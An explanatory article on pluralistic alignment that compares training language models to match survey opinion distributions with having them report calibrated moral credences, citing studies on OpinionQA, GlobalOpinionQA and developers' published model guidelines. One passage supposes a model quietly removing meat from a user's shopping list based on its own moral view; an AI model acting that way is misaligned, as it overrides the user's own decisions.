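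However, drawing answers separately for each question loses the connections between them. For example, someone who objects to eating meat is less likely than average to support subsidies for cattle farmers. A model that could simulate whole respondents in the right proportions, with answers that fit together, would therefore be valuable. This is a good reason to build specialised simulators, or to train models to sample properly when a prompt asks for it, but it is no reason for an assistant to answer a user's moral question with a random draw.

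### Which people and which kind of match

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and classifies their targets by what a model should do with disagreement and whose answers count as the standard. Besides Overton and distributional pluralism, the targets include steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully follows a perspective or group named in the prompt. Only 29 of the works specified both what to do with disagreement and whose answers to use, and based the human standard on real data.

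| What the model should do | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the reasonable views (Overton) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a named perspective (steerable) | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match the shares (distributional) | 3 | 10 | 5 |

These counts cover only the works that met the review's criteria, but they suggest that researchers have paid much more attention to matching or imitating groups than to checking whether a reply covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup hold. Work on Overton pluralism has continued, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes it a training target. Every cell in the table compares a model with people, so a model's own confidence that eating meat is acceptable doesn't belong in any of them.

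Wu and Bodhwani also show why the choice of group matters. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer some option. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts 50% overall, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6. A model can therefore match a country's overall distribution perfectly and still be seriously wrong about groups within it.

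### Training on survey answers

The most direct way to match a population is to train on its survey answers. Jo did this with Llama 3.2 (1B), a small post-trained model, using 70% of the questions in OpinionQA for training and keeping 15% for the final test. The penalty for each question was

−Σ (share of people who chose the option) × ln(probability the model gives it)

This is the same penalty used in pretraining, but with survey shares instead of text frequencies, so it corrects for some people writing much more than others.

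Before training, the model's average Wasserstein distance from the survey answers was 0.22. Training reduced it to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so the improvement carried over almost completely. Tuning a single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the survey results in advance.

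Jo then trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. The match improved in every combination but one. Some of the largest gains came from training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions, which makes sense because these opinions are connected. But the model may also have learned to spread its probability more evenly in general, which would help on almost any survey. The single temperature adjustment, which teaches the model nothing about particular opinions, achieved more than half of the total improvement.

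The side effects support this suspicion. After training, the model was less certain and less accurate on most of the MMLU subjects that Jo reports, even though those questions have correct answers. The training had apparently made the model spread its answers on factual questions too, although such a spread suits opinion surveys.

The training brought the probabilities of the option letters closer to American opinion, but the model's ordinary replies hardly changed. Jo generated 100 replies to each of eight open questions, including one about the death penalty and one about universal healthcare, and saw no discernible difference from the original model. If the letter probabilities had expressed the model's own moral credences, its free replies would probably have changed too, though a test of one very small model on eight questions isn't enough to establish this.

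Matching is harder when people can answer in their own words. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud* that 100 people had answered, such as what people read besides books. The average total variation distance on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. The trained model also cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without their punchlines, probably because it had learned to give very short answers.

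### Building a population out of groups

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate a country's opinions without training on any survey answers. Their method assembles a population when the question is asked:

1. A language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. The method always includes age and gender.
2. The method combines these attributes into groups and estimates each group's size by multiplying the shares of its attributes in public statistics. A language model then removes implausible groups.
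3. A language model invents a typical person for each group and writes several different perspectives that such people might have.
4. A model answers the survey question from each perspective. The method averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

The sizes are rough because multiplying the shares assumes that the attributes are unrelated. If half of a country's adults are over 45 and 40% are religious, the method estimates that 20% are both. If older people are more religious than younger ones, the real share is higher.

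Wu and colleagues tested the method on 2,088 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, covering 28,763 question-country pairs. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey answers. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, averages the answers of models trained on text from different communities.

| Method | Mistral (7B) | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Qwen3 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
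| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Groups weighted by population | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| Groups weighted equally | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

With equal weights, the distances were 13% to 25% lower than Modular Pluralism's. On a health and environment subset, the method's best version improved on Modular Pluralism by 8% to 26%. In a separate comparison, the method did better on three of the four models than an approach that trains on survey answers. That approach gave the best result of all with Mistral (0.217) and a very poor one with Qwen2.5 (0.539).

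The small advantage of equal weights is odd, because weighting by size would give exactly the right answer if the group estimates and sizes were correct. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight, which helps explain the result. For example, suppose that 70% of a country belongs to a group in which 90% accept eating meat, and 30% belongs to a group in which 50% do. The true share is 78%. If the model estimates 100% for the larger group and is right about the smaller one, weighting by size gives 85%, while equal weights give 75%. Equal weights come closer because giving the larger group too little weight partly offsets the model's overestimate for that group.

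The researchers read the answers from token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 0.62/0.38 split into about 0.99/0.01. Each perspective therefore contributes close to a single answer, and most of the spread in the final estimate comes from the variety of perspectives. The low temperature probably also put the prompt that only names the country at a disadvantage, since that prompt lacked this variety. The method produces a useful population estimate, but because the spread comes from descriptions of people, it isn't evidence that the model's own probabilities matched the population.

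### Reporting moral uncertainty

A model could instead hold its own credence in a moral claim and report it to anyone who asks. The published aims of two leading developers are closer to this than to matching a population's answers.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 revision, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty under the spec includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Answering "yes" to 80% of users and "no" to the rest would hide whatever uncertainty the model had.

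OpenAI's Model Spec also limits what a model may do with its own view. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what future society should choose. The model may raise considerations that help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this approach, a model could tell a user that it is 60% confident that eating meat is acceptable, but it should not quietly remove the meat from a shopping list.

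Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic's summary says it wants Claude to act well "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement", naming uncertainty and disagreement separately. Mowshowitz reports in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the constitution's list of honesty properties includes being calibrated. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, by rickmossart, quotes a version of the text that recommends "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" and compares ethics to open questions in physics and unsolved problems in mathematics. That comparison fits a credence much better than a population share, because physicists don't base their confidence in a theory on public opinion.

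A model that has a credence need not volunteer it. An article in Lawfare describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as prescribing professional reticence on contested political and social questions. The constitution is a statement of intent, however, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals.

The two aims can easily lead to different answers in the running example. Suppose that 80% of a country's adults accept eating meat and that the arguments, properly weighed, support a credence of 0.60 that it is acceptable. The 0.60 is stipulated because nobody knows the right figure. The table describes four models' replies when users ask whether eating meat is acceptable.

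| Reply | Share of replies that favour "acceptable" | Matches the country | Reports a credence of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat "yes" or "no", at random | 80% | Yes | No |
| "Probably, but I'm only about 60% confident" | 100% | No | Yes |
| Whatever the user already thinks | 80%, if users are typical | Only across all users | No |
| The case for each side, with no verdict | None | No | No |

The model that answers at random could be 99% confident that eating meat is acceptable, or have no credence at all, and its answers would still match the country's distribution exactly. The model that reports 60% gives everyone the same answer, so the total variation distance between its verdicts and the country's is 0.20.

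The two models should also change their answers for different reasons. If both were deployed in the country where 34% of adults accept eating meat, the matched model would have to start answering "no" most of the time, while the other should stay at 60% unless it learned something new about the ethics of eating meat.

One model can still serve both purposes if people ask for each quantity separately. It could answer in the proportions people do when a researcher asks it to simulate respondents, and give its credence when a user asks what it thinks. It could also give both in one reply, for example that about 80% of adults in the country accept eating meat and that it is about 60% confident they are right.
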